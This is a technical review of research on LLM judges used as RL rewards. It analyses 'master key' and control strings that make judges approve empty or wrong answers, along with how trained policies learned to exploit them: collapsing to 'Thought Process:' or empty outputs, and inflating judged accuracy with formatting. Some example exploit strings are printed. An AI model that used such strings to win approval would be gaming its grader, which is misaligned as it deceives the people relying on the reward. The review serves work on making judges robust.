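Here $F_{ij}$ is the logit gap when string $j$ is the response to question $i$, and the bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The $N$ questions are ones on which the judge correctly outputs No without a control string. A question counts as a success if even one of hundreds of strings succeeds, so the rate is much higher than the success rate of a typical string.

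For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the search found 936 strings, which Li and colleagues ranked by how many search questions each had succeeded on.

| Strings tried on each question | Share of questions with at least one Yes |
|---|---|
| Top 1 | 32.7% |
| Top 2 | 44.1% |
| Top 10 | 61.5% |
| Top 70 | 71.0% |
| All 936 | 99.85% |

If ten strings each worked on 32.7% of questions, independently of one another, 98% of questions would have at least one string that worked. The actual figure for the top ten is 61.5%, so the best strings mostly succeed on the same questions. The rise from 71.0% to 99.85% comes from hundreds of weaker strings that together cover the remaining questions. Even 936 strings that each worked on only 0.7% of questions, again independently, would have an any-of-K rate of about 99.85%.

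The any-of-K rate therefore measures how many questions have some weakness that a short string can exploit. The single-string FPR is much closer to the reward that a policy would earn by repeating one string. Across 156,504 measurements, its median was 30.3%, a quarter of the strings exceeded 63.2% and a tenth exceeded 80.7%. These figures are high partly because the strings had already succeeded in the search. Li and colleagues also left out two of the 24 pairs, which had too few successful single strings.

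A median of 30.3% is still serious for a judge that should approve none of these responses, and some single strings are approved far more often. Qwen3-30B approved one ordinary word, given as the whole response, on 65% of AIME questions, 85% of MATH, 87% of GSM8K and 50% of Multi-subject RLVR. It also approved at least 99.9% of correct answers, so its accuracy on those did not reveal the problem. For a training pipeline, this is worse than a 100% any-of-K rate, because a policy would have to learn only one word.

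The number of strings also complicates the comparison with master keys. When Li and colleagues tried all ten master keys on each question, the six general-purpose judges approved at least one key on an average of 61% of questions in AIME, 72% in MATH, 97% in GSM8K and 54% in Multi-subject RLVR. The strings from their automatic search usually scored higher, but there were often hundreds of them. For Llama-3.3-70B on MATH, the ten master keys scored 68.0%, while the search's ten top-ranked strings scored 61.5%. In that case, the search's advantage came from the number of strings it found. The master keys also scored much higher on one pair, Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, with 99.2% against 69.3%.

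Many strings work on more than one kind of question. On average, 36.8% of the strings that worked on one dataset also worked on at least one other, and 10.0% worked on all four. Some also affect judges that don't answer Yes or No. Li and colleagues tried strings found with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on LMUnit-70B, a reward model that scores responses from 1 to 5. It gave 37.7% of a set of bad responses a score of 4 or more without the strings, and a reported 80.9% with them. The second figure is an average over the most successful string of each length, so it overstates the effect of a typical string.

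### When the wrong solution stays in place

Both the master-key experiments and the 22-of-24 result come from replacement tests, in which the string is the entire response. The results are easy to interpret because no partly correct work could have earned the Yes. The tests also match the behavior of a policy that no longer attempts the problems. Gupta and Joshi nevertheless treat the 22-of-24 result as an upper bound, because a policy that still attempts the problems would usually write a solution along with the string.

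Li and colleagues used an append test for that case. They wrote a short sentence that gave the reference answer to a different question as the final answer, then added a control string at the end. Without the string, the judges approved 0% to 2% of these wrong answers. The table compares the two tests by any-of-K rate, averaged over the four datasets.

| Judge | Replacement test | Append test |
|---|---|---|
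| Omni-Judge | 86.3% | 58.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 90.6% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B | 100.0% | 23.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 99.8% | 8.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.6% | 3.5% |
| Multi-sub RM | 6.2% | 0.0% |
| Master-RM | 5.8% | 0.0% |

A wrong answer gives the judge something to compare with the reference, which probably explains much of the drop, but the size of the drop varies greatly between judges. Qwen3-30B failed almost three times as often as Qwen3-4B in the append test. The replacement test can't distinguish between them because both failed on every question.

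Li and colleagues conclude that judges built on Llama are vulnerable to appended strings, while those built on Qwen and Gemma mostly resist them. The averages fit this conclusion, but the test included only two Llama-based judges, and their results differ. Llama-3.2-3B failed on 62% of AIME questions and 2% of GSM8K questions. Omni-Judge failed on at least 41% of the questions in every dataset, mostly because of strings that imitate chat formatting.

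The append rates are also any-of-K rates, and they come from fairly small samples. For Qwen3-30B, 23.0% means that for 46 of 200 questions, at least one of about 830 strings succeeded. A policy that always added the same string would succeed less often. Most of the other general-purpose judges were tested with fewer strings, between 344 and 531, so their rates look slightly better by comparison.

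In another respect, the append test may be too easy for the judges. The wrong answer belongs to an unrelated question, so it may be a number of the wrong size or not a number at all. Real mistakes are often more plausible. In the earlier example about four-digit numbers, the wrong answer of 216 follows a reasonable-looking derivation and is half the correct answer. Li and colleagues didn't test whether control strings work better after a solution like that.

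### Conflicting results for two specialised judges

Zhao et al. and Li et al. tested the same ten master keys on General-Verifier and Omni-Judge and got incompatible results. Each cell in the table shows the highest FPR of any single key in Zhao et al.'s test, followed by the any-of-10 rate in Li et al.'s test.

| Judge | AIME | MATH | GSM8K | Multi-subject RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-Verifier | 87.0% / 0.00% | 66.8% / 0.00% | 53.4% / 0.00% | 26.7% / 0.02% |
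| Omni-Judge | 13.9% / 0.00% | 49.4% / 0.01% | 24.9% / 0.00% | 54.1% / 0.34% |
| Multi-sub RM | 0.0% / 0.00% | 0.3% / 0.55% | 0.0% / 0.00% | 0.5% / 0.63% |

The different measures can't explain this. On the same questions, the second number should be at least as high as the first, because an any-of-10 rate can't be lower than the rate of the best single key. The two papers' question sets differed somewhat, but that could hardly reduce 87% to zero. Their results for Multi-sub RM agree closely.

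General-Verifier and Omni-Judge write other text before the verdict, which Multi-sub RM does not do, so the conflict may come from how the researchers ran these two judges or read their outputs. The prompts look the same in both papers, and both teams used temperature zero.

One known difference is output length. Li and colleagues list a five-token limit for their evaluations, while Zhao and colleagues mention no limit for the judges. General-Verifier can't finish its reasoning in five tokens, so if a program counted every output without a Yes as a No, the judge would seem to reject every master key and every correct answer. But Li and colleagues report that Omni-Judge approved 98.5% of correct answers and that General-Verifier, in a separate test on MATH, approved 99%. Perhaps those runs had a longer limit, or the program read the verdict from the logits at a chosen position. Li and colleagues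 don't explain how they handled these two judges in the master-key test.

Other evidence suggests that General-Verifier is indeed prone to approving empty or manipulative responses. When Li and colleagues later used it as a training reward, it approved solutions that had been cut off before reaching an answer. In another test, they gave it strings that imitated the headings of its prompt, and it answered Yes on 32% of MATH questions. Lyu and colleagues also ran General-Verifier with its own prompt. They included it in a group of judges selected for approving at least one of their 14 strings about 10% of the time. None of these studies repeats the test of the ten master keys, but all of their results fit Zhao and colleagues' high rates better than a rate of zero.

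Two papers report conflicting results for Omni-Judge. In a training run by Li and colleagues, it rejected a small policy's empty and degenerate responses, but in a test by Zhao and colleagues, it approved a blank space on 49.4% of MATH questions. The papers don't give enough detail to explain the difference. Rerunning the ten keys without a tight limit on the judges' output length, and publishing the complete outputs, would show whether the verdicts differ or the two teams only read them differently.

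## How false approvals spread through reinforcement learning

The tests described so far gave judges fixed strings. In training, the policy generates the responses, and every wrong approval makes similar responses more likely in the next round. A judge that approves empty responses does no harm if the policy never submits one, but it can ruin the run if the policy submits one early on.

### One approved empty response in a group of four

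The weight that GRPO gives each response, its reward minus the group's mean divided by the group's standard deviation, is called the response's advantage. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) contrasts this with the older method PPO, which relies on a second network, the value network. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, write the GRPO update as

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

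where $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights, $\eta$ for the learning rate and $A_i$ for the advantage of response $y_i$ to prompt $x$. The gradient term is the change in the weights that most increases the probability of that response, and the advantage sets its sign and size.

Suppose the policy writes four responses to a hard problem. Three are real attempts with wrong answers, and the judge rejects them. The fourth is empty, and the judge approves it. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the empty response gets an advantage of 0.75/0.43, or 1.73, and each attempt gets −0.58. The update makes the empty response more likely and all three attempts less likely.

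| Approved responses in the group | Advantage if approved | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | – | 0 |
| 1 of 4 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | – |

An empty response is also easy to reinforce because it depends on a single choice, outputting the end-of-response token first, while a solution depends on hundreds of choices.

As empty responses become common, training discourages honest attempts. If three of the four responses are empty and approved, a correct attempt also gets a reward of 1, so all four advantages are zero and the correct solution is not reinforced. A wrong attempt gets an advantage of −1.73. For a policy that solves 15% of problems, the average advantage of trying is therefore 0.85 × −1.73, or about −1.47, and it stays negative at any accuracy below 100%.

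Once all four responses in a group are empty and approved, every advantage is zero, so the rewards no longer change the policy, even though it has stopped solving problems. A question on which the judge rejects empty responses may not help either. At temperature zero, a judge gives four identical responses to the same question the same verdict, so all four rewards are zero and the rewards again produce no update. The rewards can correct the policy only if it still writes different responses to the same prompt.

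Many pipelines also penalise the policy for moving away from its starting point, measured by the KL divergence between the current and starting models' output probabilities. This penalty still acts when every advantage is zero, but it has to be strong enough to outweigh the rewards that caused the drift. Another common variant, DAPO, filters out groups in which all rewards are equal, as Gupta and Joshi describe. Those groups had no effect anyway, so removing them doesn't push the policy back toward solving problems.

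### Errors unrelated to a response's content

Not every wrong approval starts this process. Suppose a judge approves a fraction $f$ of wrong responses and rejects a fraction $g$ of correct ones, regardless of what they contain. If the policy is right with probability $p$, its expected reward is

$$(1-g)\,p + f\,(1-p) = f + (1 - f - g)\,p$$

For the judge in the earlier example, this is 0.12 + 0.78$p$, so the policy can increase its expected reward only by solving more problems. If $f + g$ is above 1, solving fewer problems increases the expected reward.

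Rad and colleagues worked out how fast a policy learns under such errors. Let $b$ be the probability of a wrong response to a given prompt, and let $J = 1 - f - g$, which equals TPR minus FPR. In their simplified model of GRPO,

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\sigma(b)}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where $\sigma(b)$ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If $J$ is positive, $b$ shrinks toward zero, and noise affects only the speed. If $J$ is negative, $b$ grows toward 1. The rate is also zero when $b$ is exactly 1, because a policy that never produces a correct response gives training nothing to reinforce.

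They tested the prediction by adding random errors to the rewards while training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when $J$ was above zero and fell when it was below. However, the prediction that training will reach the same endpoint assumes unlimited training. Gupta and Joshi report that with $J$ at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 with correct rewards.

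In other experiments too, some policies, but not all, tolerated a lot of random error. In one that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, against 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although $J$ was still 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. Results from Qwen models may overstate the tolerance. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with entirely random rewards raised its MATH-500 accuracy by 21.4 points, and the gain didn't carry over to other model families. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possible explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems.

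### Errors the policy can learn to trigger

The calculation changes if a recognisable pattern attracts the errors. Let $e$ be the share of the policy's responses that show the pattern, $a$ the judge's approval rate for them and $h$ its approval rate for all other responses. The covariance between the pattern and the reward is

$$e\,(1-e)\,(a-h)$$

In evolutionary biology, the Price equation links the spread of a trait to its covariance with reproductive success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the equation to reinforcement learning, with reward in place of reproductive success. In its simplest experiment, GRPO trained a toy policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that correlated with quality still became more common. A trait that no action displayed could not become more or less common.

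Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) addresses the same question with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make traits more or less common. Both frameworks cover traits in general. A judge that approves empty responses is a special case, because its mistakes make a useless trait correlate with reward.

The covariance formula implies that a pattern spreads if the judge approves it more often than the policy's other responses, even if the judge rejects it most of the time. If a judge errs on 2% of both correct and incorrect ordinary responses, a policy that solves 15% of problems earns an average reward of about 0.16 from honest attempts. The median control string in Li and colleagues' search won approval on 30.3% of questions, so it would nearly double that policy's reward. A policy that solves 60% of problems earns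 about 0.60 from honest attempts, so the same string would lower its reward, even though the judge is equally vulnerable in both cases.

The judge's average accuracy does not reveal this in advance. If one response in 10,000 is empty at the start, approving every empty response barely changes the measured FPR, and $J$ stays close to 0.96. The FPR rises only after the policy has learned to submit empty responses.

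In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimals, and added errors to an otherwise perfect checker. With correct rewards, both models' accuracy rose from about 20% to about 90%.

Random errors delayed learning but had little effect on final accuracy. Rejecting correct answers that had a particular feature also mostly delayed learning, because the policies learned to avoid the feature. When the checker rejected every answer in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese. OLMo inserted repetitive English words, which made the language detector misclassify its responses.

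Wrong approvals did lasting damage. In one test, the checker approved any response that contained a chosen word. Gupta and Joshi report that when the word was "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% for correct rewards. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%. Responses that opened with "Certainly" usually went on to do the arithmetic properly. Accuracy was much lower with "python" because those responses contained imitation code followed by an invented output, so rewarding the word also rewarded making up the answer.

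Egashira and colleagues measure this association with what they call conditional advantage. If $n$ responses contain a trigger, and correct rewards would have given them the advantages $A_1, \dots, A_n$, the trigger's conditional advantage is their average:

$$C = \frac{A_1 + \dots + A_n}{n}$$

A positive value means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. Across many three-token triggers, those that started out common and had a negative value led to collapse, while those with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare triggers with a negative value tended to disappear on their own.

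They also found that a checker with a lower error rate can do more damage. In one experiment, the checker accepted answers within a certain distance of the correct one, on either side. Nearly every response was earning a reward by about step 50, and accuracy stopped improving. Halving the range to cover only answers above the correct one, or only answers below it, reduced the initial FPR but led to worse final accuracy, especially for OLMo. The one-sided range probably taught the policy to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

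Occasional correct rewards can prevent some of this damage. When a perfect checker was used on every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With "python" as the trigger, training still collapsed, and only using the perfect checker on every second step prevented it. Even then, the policy usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct working.

These experiments used simple rules instead of a language model, so every error could be measured. They don't show whether a policy would find an LLM judge's weak points without help.

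### A policy that learned to write "Thought Process:"

False approvals spread through training in the run that led Zhao and colleagues to study master keys. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions from the WebInstructSub dataset, with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the judge. They used REINFORCE, a simpler algorithm than GRPO, with normalised rewards and four responses per question. During training, the average response shrank to fewer than 30 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model rose sharply. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01 did not prevent this.

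They then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. It answered 94.26% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3.00% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." The other responses they list are similar openings, such as "To solve this problem, follow these steps:". The judge approved about 90% of the responses, so the policy looked excellent when measured by the training reward alone.

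The judge's approval rate is consistent with its results on the fixed master keys, where it approved "Thought process:" for 67% to 91% of questions, depending on the benchmark. The phrase was probably also easy for the policy to find, because solutions often begin with such an opening and the policy only had to stop after it.

It's less obvious why one phrase came to dominate, since the judge approved several others about as often. In Rad and colleagues' model, when several kinds of correct response earn the same reward, the one that was most probable at the start eventually takes over. The same mathematics applies to wrong responses if the judge treats them as correct. That would explain a near-total preference for one phrase, though Zhao and colleagues didn't measure how common each phrase was before training.

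This is a single run, so it shows that a collapse of this kind can happen, but not how often.

### Twenty runs with an unprotected judge

Li and colleagues repeated training with different random seeds, which gives a rough idea of how often false approvals spread. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small policy, with Qwen3-30B as the judge. They did ten runs on MATH and ten on GSM8K, each with 500 problems and 500 steps. At each step the policy generated four responses to each of four problems, for a total of 8,000 responses per run. They never showed the policy any of the control strings from their search.

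A response counted as a false positive if the judge approved it but it didn't contain the reference answer. Li and colleagues call a run collapsed if it produced at least 200 false positives, which is only 2.5% of the responses. A run can therefore cross the threshold while the policy is still solving problems.

| | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least 200 false positives | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
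| Mean false positives per run | 655 | 665 |
| Median false positives per run | 168 | 86 |
| Approvals that were correct, mean over runs | 52.5% | 78.6% |
| Responses that were correct | 15.4% | 6.2% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few runs had very many false positives. In the worst GSM8K run, the judge wrongly approved 5,629 of the 8,000 responses, only 7.3% of its approvals were correct, and the policy's final responses were empty. The other nine GSM8K runs averaged 114 false positives. Two of those nine also count as collapsed, with 275 and 236 false positives, but about 80% of the judge's approvals in them were still correct, and the final responses averaged 40 and 34 words. Only one GSM8K run resembles the collapse that Zhao and colleagues saw. The evidence from MATH is stronger because final responses averaged fewer than 30 words in five of the ten runs, and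 Li and colleagues report that responses in the runs with many false positives also shrank until they were empty.

Of the 13,190 false positives across both datasets, 88% were empty responses. This figure mostly reflects the worst runs, since a single GSM8K run contributed 43% of the total. A smaller group of false positives imitated chat formatting. On MATH, 33 responses repeated the label that introduces an assistant's turn, and on GSM8K more than 200 contained phrases like "You are a helpful assistant". Li and colleagues' automatic search had found similar strings.

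The count could be too high, because a correct answer in an unusual form would count as a false positive, or too low, because a wrong response that happened to contain the right number would not. Li and colleagues recommend using their accuracy figures only to compare conditions. These errors can't explain thousands of empty responses, though, and none of the 20 runs with a retrained version of the judge reached 200 false positives.

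The small policy here solved only about one MATH problem in seven, so honest attempts earned little reward, which is probably why empty responses persisted. Egashira and colleagues' results might suggest that empty responses should disappear, since they are rare at first and always wrong. However, their policies soon learned to solve most of the arithmetic problems, so honest attempts were often rewarded. Gupta and Joshi describe a similar result from a study in which policies could overwrite their own grader. Those policies were most likely to succeed at cheating when legitimate reward was scarce.

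Chance probably explains much of the difference between seeds. At the rate of contentless or manipulative responses in Lyu and colleagues' sample, 8,000 responses would contain about one on average, and many runs would contain none. This estimate is rough because their policy was a different model, but it makes very different outcomes plausible for two runs with the same settings. Gupta and Joshi report that the collapsed MATH runs had mostly settled on empty outputs within about 170 steps.

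### Weaknesses the policy doesn't find

In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained the same small policy with Omni-Judge. Omni-Judge had done much worse than Qwen3-30B in their append test, but this run didn't collapse. Most of the strings that drew false approvals from Omni-Judge imitate chat formatting, which the policy didn't produce on its own. Omni-Judge rejected the policy's empty and degenerate responses.

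The two judges therefore rank differently in static tests and in training. A weakness found in static tests affects training only if the policy produces a response that triggers it. A different policy might have triggered Omni-Judge's weakness, especially one whose earlier training made it more likely to repeat chat formatting. The absence of a collapse is evidence only about Omni-Judge paired with this policy.

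Other work also suggests that some errors are harder for policies to find than others. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment that deliberately added eight biases to judges. Policies began to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Biases less closely tied to the task took longer to find. A short training run could therefore miss a weakness that a longer one would expose.

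Li and colleagues also tested a larger policy, Qwen2.5-7B, with the original Qwen3-30B judge on MATH. Three runs produced 96, 164 and 191 false positives, all below the threshold of 200, and on average 85% of the judge's approvals were correct. They conclude that the stronger policy solves more problems and exploits the judge less. This fits the earlier calculation, because honest attempts earn the stronger policy more reward.

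The evidence for this is thin. The median of these three runs, 164, is almost the same as the small policy's 168. The larger policy's advantage is that it had no extreme runs, but if each run had a 50% chance of collapse, all three would still avoid it one time in eight. The false positives also include ordinary grading mistakes, so they don't necessarily show exploitation. A larger policy doesn't guarantee safety either, since the policy in Zhao and colleagues' collapsed run also had 7 billion parameters, though it started from a base model and trained with a different judge.

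### Wrong answers that look better

False approvals can also spread while the policy keeps writing full answers. Gupta and Joshi report a rubric-based training run on medical questions with a weak judge. Among the criteria the judge newly credited, the share it credited wrongly rose from 39% to 65% as training went on.

Jinyan Su describes a more dramatic case in the blog post *When the Judge Gets Played* (2026), which covers 16 training runs combining four models with four mixtures of rewards. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions, with GPT-4o as the judge. Nothing unusual happened for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions it had never trained on, jumped from about 5% to about 95%. None of the other 15 runs showed such a jump.

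GPT-4o's verdict was close to a first-token verdict, because the model had to classify each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted in at most ten tokens, which left no room for reasoning. The prompt was long and full of examples. The temperature was 0.5, so the verdict could vary. But when Su had GPT-4o grade the same responses five times, 95% to 97% of them got the same grade every time, so random variation wasn't the cause.

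In a sample of 150 SimpleQA questions, the share of answers GPT-4o marked correct rose from 5.3% before training to 31.3% at the end. The share containing the reference answer or its main words fell from 8.0% to 6.7%, a drop of two questions. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o marked 50.7% of the answers correct, but only 16.0% contained the reference. The post doesn't explain why the training curve reached 95% when the final SimpleQA sample gave 31.3%, so the lower figure is safer to use.

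The trained model's answers were longer and had headings, bold text and bullet points. To test whether the layout was responsible, Su had a language model reformat the answers from several runs without changing their content, and then had GPT-4o grade them again. Reformatting raised the untrained model's judged accuracy on SimpleQA from 5.3% to 17.3%, or to 20.0% when a different model did the reformatting. The trained model's judged accuracy rose ten points with the first reformatter and fell about one point with the second. On HotpotQA, the trained model's judged accuracy fell with both.

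Formatting influenced the judge but may not explain the whole increase. Reformatting the untrained model's answers added 12 to 15 points, while training had added 26. More than half of the trained model's HotpotQA answers also had a "Key context" section with invented information, so training changed their content as well as their layout. The reformatting model may have made small changes to the content too, and the post doesn't report how many reformatted answers contained the reference.

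The result was a plateau in Egashira and colleagues' sense, since the model kept answering questions but got no better at them. A test with master keys would also have missed the problem, because the responses weren't empty. Comparing the judge's verdicts with a simple search for the reference answer was enough to expose it.

Su then replaced the judge's prompt with a five-line version that asked for exactly one word, CORRECT or INCORRECT, at temperature zero. Reward hacking didn't appear in any of the later runs. This is only weak evidence that the new prompt is safer, because reward hacking had appeared in just one of 16 runs with the old prompt, and Su changed the prompt, the temperature and the choice of verdicts at the same time. The result is still some evidence against the idea that shortening a verdict to one word must make a judge easier to exploit.

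## Explanations for why the verdict moves so easily

Qwen3-30B approves at least 99.9% of correct answers and at most 2% of ordinary wrong ones, yet it also approves the single word "Okay" on most mathematics questions. The judge can compare two answers, but it often fails when the response contains none. Researchers have suggested that the last step of the model may be too simple, or that the judge may answer the question itself, mistake text in the response for part of the prompt, or be biased toward Yes. Published experiments partly separate these explanations, and the explanation that fits differs from judge to judge.

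### A simple readout at the end of the network

A first-token verdict depends on where the hidden state lies along the decision direction. Li and colleagues suspected that control strings work by pushing the hidden state in a shared direction in which it moves easily. They collected 100 successful flips from each of three judges, recorded the hidden state with and without the string, and calculated the difference, $\Delta h$.

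They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most and the share of the total variance along it. The first principal component held 40% to 60% of the variance. If the shifts varied equally in all 3,584 dimensions, each direction would hold about 0.03%. This comparison slightly overstates the result, because the first component of any 100 shifts must hold at least 1%, but 40% is still far above that.

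Li and colleagues also measured the cosine between the average shift and the decision direction. A cosine of 0 means the two are perpendicular, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. A negative cosine means the shift favours Yes. The Z-score is the number of standard deviations between the measured cosine and the average cosine of 5,000 random directions.

| Judge | Variance on first component | Cosine with decision direction | Z-score |
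|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.4% | −0.175 | −10.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.1% | −0.084 | −4.6 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 44.2% | −0.154 | −7.6 |

These cosines look small. By squared length, only 3% of the average shift in Qwen2.5-7B lies along the decision direction, and less than 1% in Llama-3.2-3B. But the effect on the logit gap also depends on the length of the shift:

$$w_F \cdot \Delta h = \lVert w_F \rVert \, \lVert \Delta h \rVert \cos\theta$$

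In the earlier worked example, where $F$ was 2, the shortest shift that brings $F$ to zero had a length of 0.87 and pointed opposite to $w_F$. A shift whose cosine with $w_F$ is −0.175 would need a length of 5.0, and one with a cosine of −0.084 would need 10.4. Shifts this long are plausible because a change in the response can alter many features of the hidden state at once, but the published table gives only the angles of the shifts, not their lengths.

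The cosine is negative because Li and colleagues included only strings that turned a No into a Yes, and any such string must have lowered $F$. Every shift in the sample therefore has a negative dot product with $w_F$, and so does the average shift. The Z-scores show that the alignment is stronger than random directions would produce, but real changes of text don't move the hidden state in random directions. Strings that failed to change the verdict would be a better comparison.

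Li and colleagues concede this selection bias in the current version of their paper, where they present the alignment as a property of the strings they found, "not as a causal mechanism". They made a stronger claim in the December 2025 version, where they inferred a shared "soft mode" from two models and the existing master keys. In physics, a soft mode is a direction in which a small force has a large effect, and they used the idea to explain why so few strings work on so many prompts. They have softened the claim only partly, since the current conclusion still describes the readout as shallow enough for such strings to flip.

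The cosines also don't track how vulnerable the judges are. Llama-3.2-3B has the weakest alignment of the three, but in the append test it failed on 27.5% of questions, compared with 3.5% for Qwen2.5-7B.

Linearity alone can't be the weakness, because other results show that linear readouts can work well. Multi-sub RM started from Qwen2.5-7B and also ends in a linear readout, but its average FPR on master keys is 1.1%, against 12.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. The linear probes that Xie and colleagues trained matched GPT-4o's labels far better than the probed model's own Yes or No did. The hidden-state analysis describes how a verdict moves, but not which features of a response move it or why the model learned to respond to them.

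### The transfer test on a 70B scalar model

A scalar reward model returns a score instead of a word, but it also usually ends in a simple readout, often a single weight vector multiplied by the final hidden state. If a simple readout makes judges fragile, replacing the word with a score shouldn't help. Li and colleagues tested this with LMUnit-70B and concluded that both output formats share the vulnerable directions.

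But LMUnit is closer to a one-word judge than its scores suggest. *LMUnit* (Saad-Falcon, Vivek and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned Llama-3.1 models to rate a response against a stated criterion. The model assigns a probability to each possible score at one output position, and the final score is the probability-weighted average of these scores, as in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. The model can write a rationale first but doesn't have to. The transfer test therefore replaces "Yes" and "No" with numbers but still takes the score from a language model's next-token probabilities.

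The test used the worse responses from RewardBench, a benchmark that pairs better responses with worse ones. With control strings, the share of these responses that LMUnit-70B scored 4 or higher rose from 37.7% to a reported 80.9%, the average of the figures in this table.

| Tokens in string | Responses scored 4 or more | Successful strings | Strings tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74.1% | 18 | 27 |
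| 3 | 64.5% | 21 | 31 |
| 4 | 100.0% | 33 | 20 |
| 5 | 80.0% | 32 | 25 |
| 6 | 83.3% | 45 | 24 |
| 7 | 83.3% | 46 | 24 |

The table is inconsistent with its own definitions. A successful string is one that raised at least one response to a score of 4 or more, so successful strings can't outnumber tested ones, but they do in the last four rows. Li and colleagues describe the percentages as shares of 100 responses, which would make them whole numbers, but every one equals 20 divided by the number in the last column, such as 20/27 for 74.1%. The baseline of 37.7% equals 20/53, and the shares of all five scores in the baseline also fit a sample of 53. A program that stopped after finding 20 high scores would produce this pattern, but Li and colleagues don't describe one.

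The strings probably raised the scores, but we can't tell from the table by how much. A score of 4 isn't necessarily a mistake, because a rejected response is only the worse of two and may still be good. Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that LMUnit-70B picks the better response in 91.6% of RewardBench pairs.

Confusion about the chat format would explain why the strings transferred to LMUnit-70B at least as well as a fragile readout would. The most successful strings combined the marker that opens an assistant's turn with the word "YES". LMUnit-70B and the model that supplied the strings both belong to the Llama family, so they use the same markers.

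### Solving the question instead of grading the response

A judge can reach a verdict without using the response by answering the question itself, finding that its own answer matches the reference answer, and outputting Yes. Zhao and colleagues sometimes saw Claude 4 Sonnet do this, against its instructions, and saw it less often in other models. They suggest that the largest Qwen2.5 models have the same tendency, which would explain how the false positive rate changes with model size.

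Among seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the smallest had the lowest false positive rate on master keys. The rate rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and climbed again at 32 and 72 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model averaged 12.6% and the largest 66.8%.

Zhao and colleagues propose a different behaviour for each stage. They suggest that the smallest model detects that two strings differ and outputs No. The next two detect loose similarities but can't check details, so they approve too many answers. The middle-sized models compare answers accurately, and the largest solve the question themselves. This account fits the curve, but much of it is speculative. The smallest model agreed with human graders barely more than chance, so its low FPR may only mean that it often outputs No. The pattern may also be specific to Qwen2.5, since LLaMA3-8B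 averages 76.9%, close to LLaMA3-70B's 80.6%.

To test the idea of self-solving, Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the reference answer. The table gives the average false positive rate (FPR) over the ten master keys.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-72B, with question | Qwen2.5-72B, without | Qwen2.5-7B, with question | Qwen2.5-7B, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
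| GSM8K | 87.6% | 0.0% | 12.8% | 0.7% |
| MATH | 78.7% | 2.8% | 22.1% | 6.1% |
| AIME | 54.0% | 0.0% | 3.9% | 0.0% |
| Multi-subject RLVR | 51.4% | 4.9% | 9.0% | 0.2% |
| NaturalReasoning | 62.3% | 50.1% | 15.2% | 2.3% |

Both prompts require exactly YES or NO, so the one-word format can't by itself explain the errors. On GSM8K, the same judge approved 87.6% of the same set of responses under one prompt and none under the other.

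On NaturalReasoning, however, Qwen2.5-72B still approved half of the contentless responses without seeing the questions, so it can't have solved them. Something other than solving the question must cause many of the errors there. Long reference answers might reveal enough of the question, but the rate fell to 4.9% on Multi-subject RLVR, which also has long reference answers.

In the full prompt, a question, the word "Solution" and a correct reference answer follow one another like a worked example in a textbook, so the judge might read the reference answer as the end of the response. Removing the question prevents the judge from solving it, but also weakens this resemblance, which may also affect the verdict. Placing the reference answer before the response would help to test this explanation.

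If judges solve the questions themselves, harder questions should produce fewer false positives, because the judge's own answer would match the reference less often. Qwen2.5-72B fits this prediction, with an average false positive rate that falls from 87.6% on GSM8K to 78.7% on MATH and 54.0% on AIME. GPT-4o's rate also falls, from 21.5% to 17.5% to 3.6%. But LLaMA3-70B's rises slightly, from 83.4% to 87.7% to 89.1%. Claude 4 Sonnet's rises from 4.7% to 25.6% to 28.2%, even though Zhao and colleagues single it out for solving questions. LLaMA3-8B averages 82.0% on AIME, and it is very unlikely to solve four out of five olympiad-level problems without writing down any steps.

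The wording of an empty response should also matter little to a judge that relies on its own answer. But on AIME, Qwen2.5-72B approved "Solution" on 90.9% of questions and a blank space on only 17.9%. Self-solving therefore can't fully explain the verdicts of even this judge, which fits the hypothesis best.

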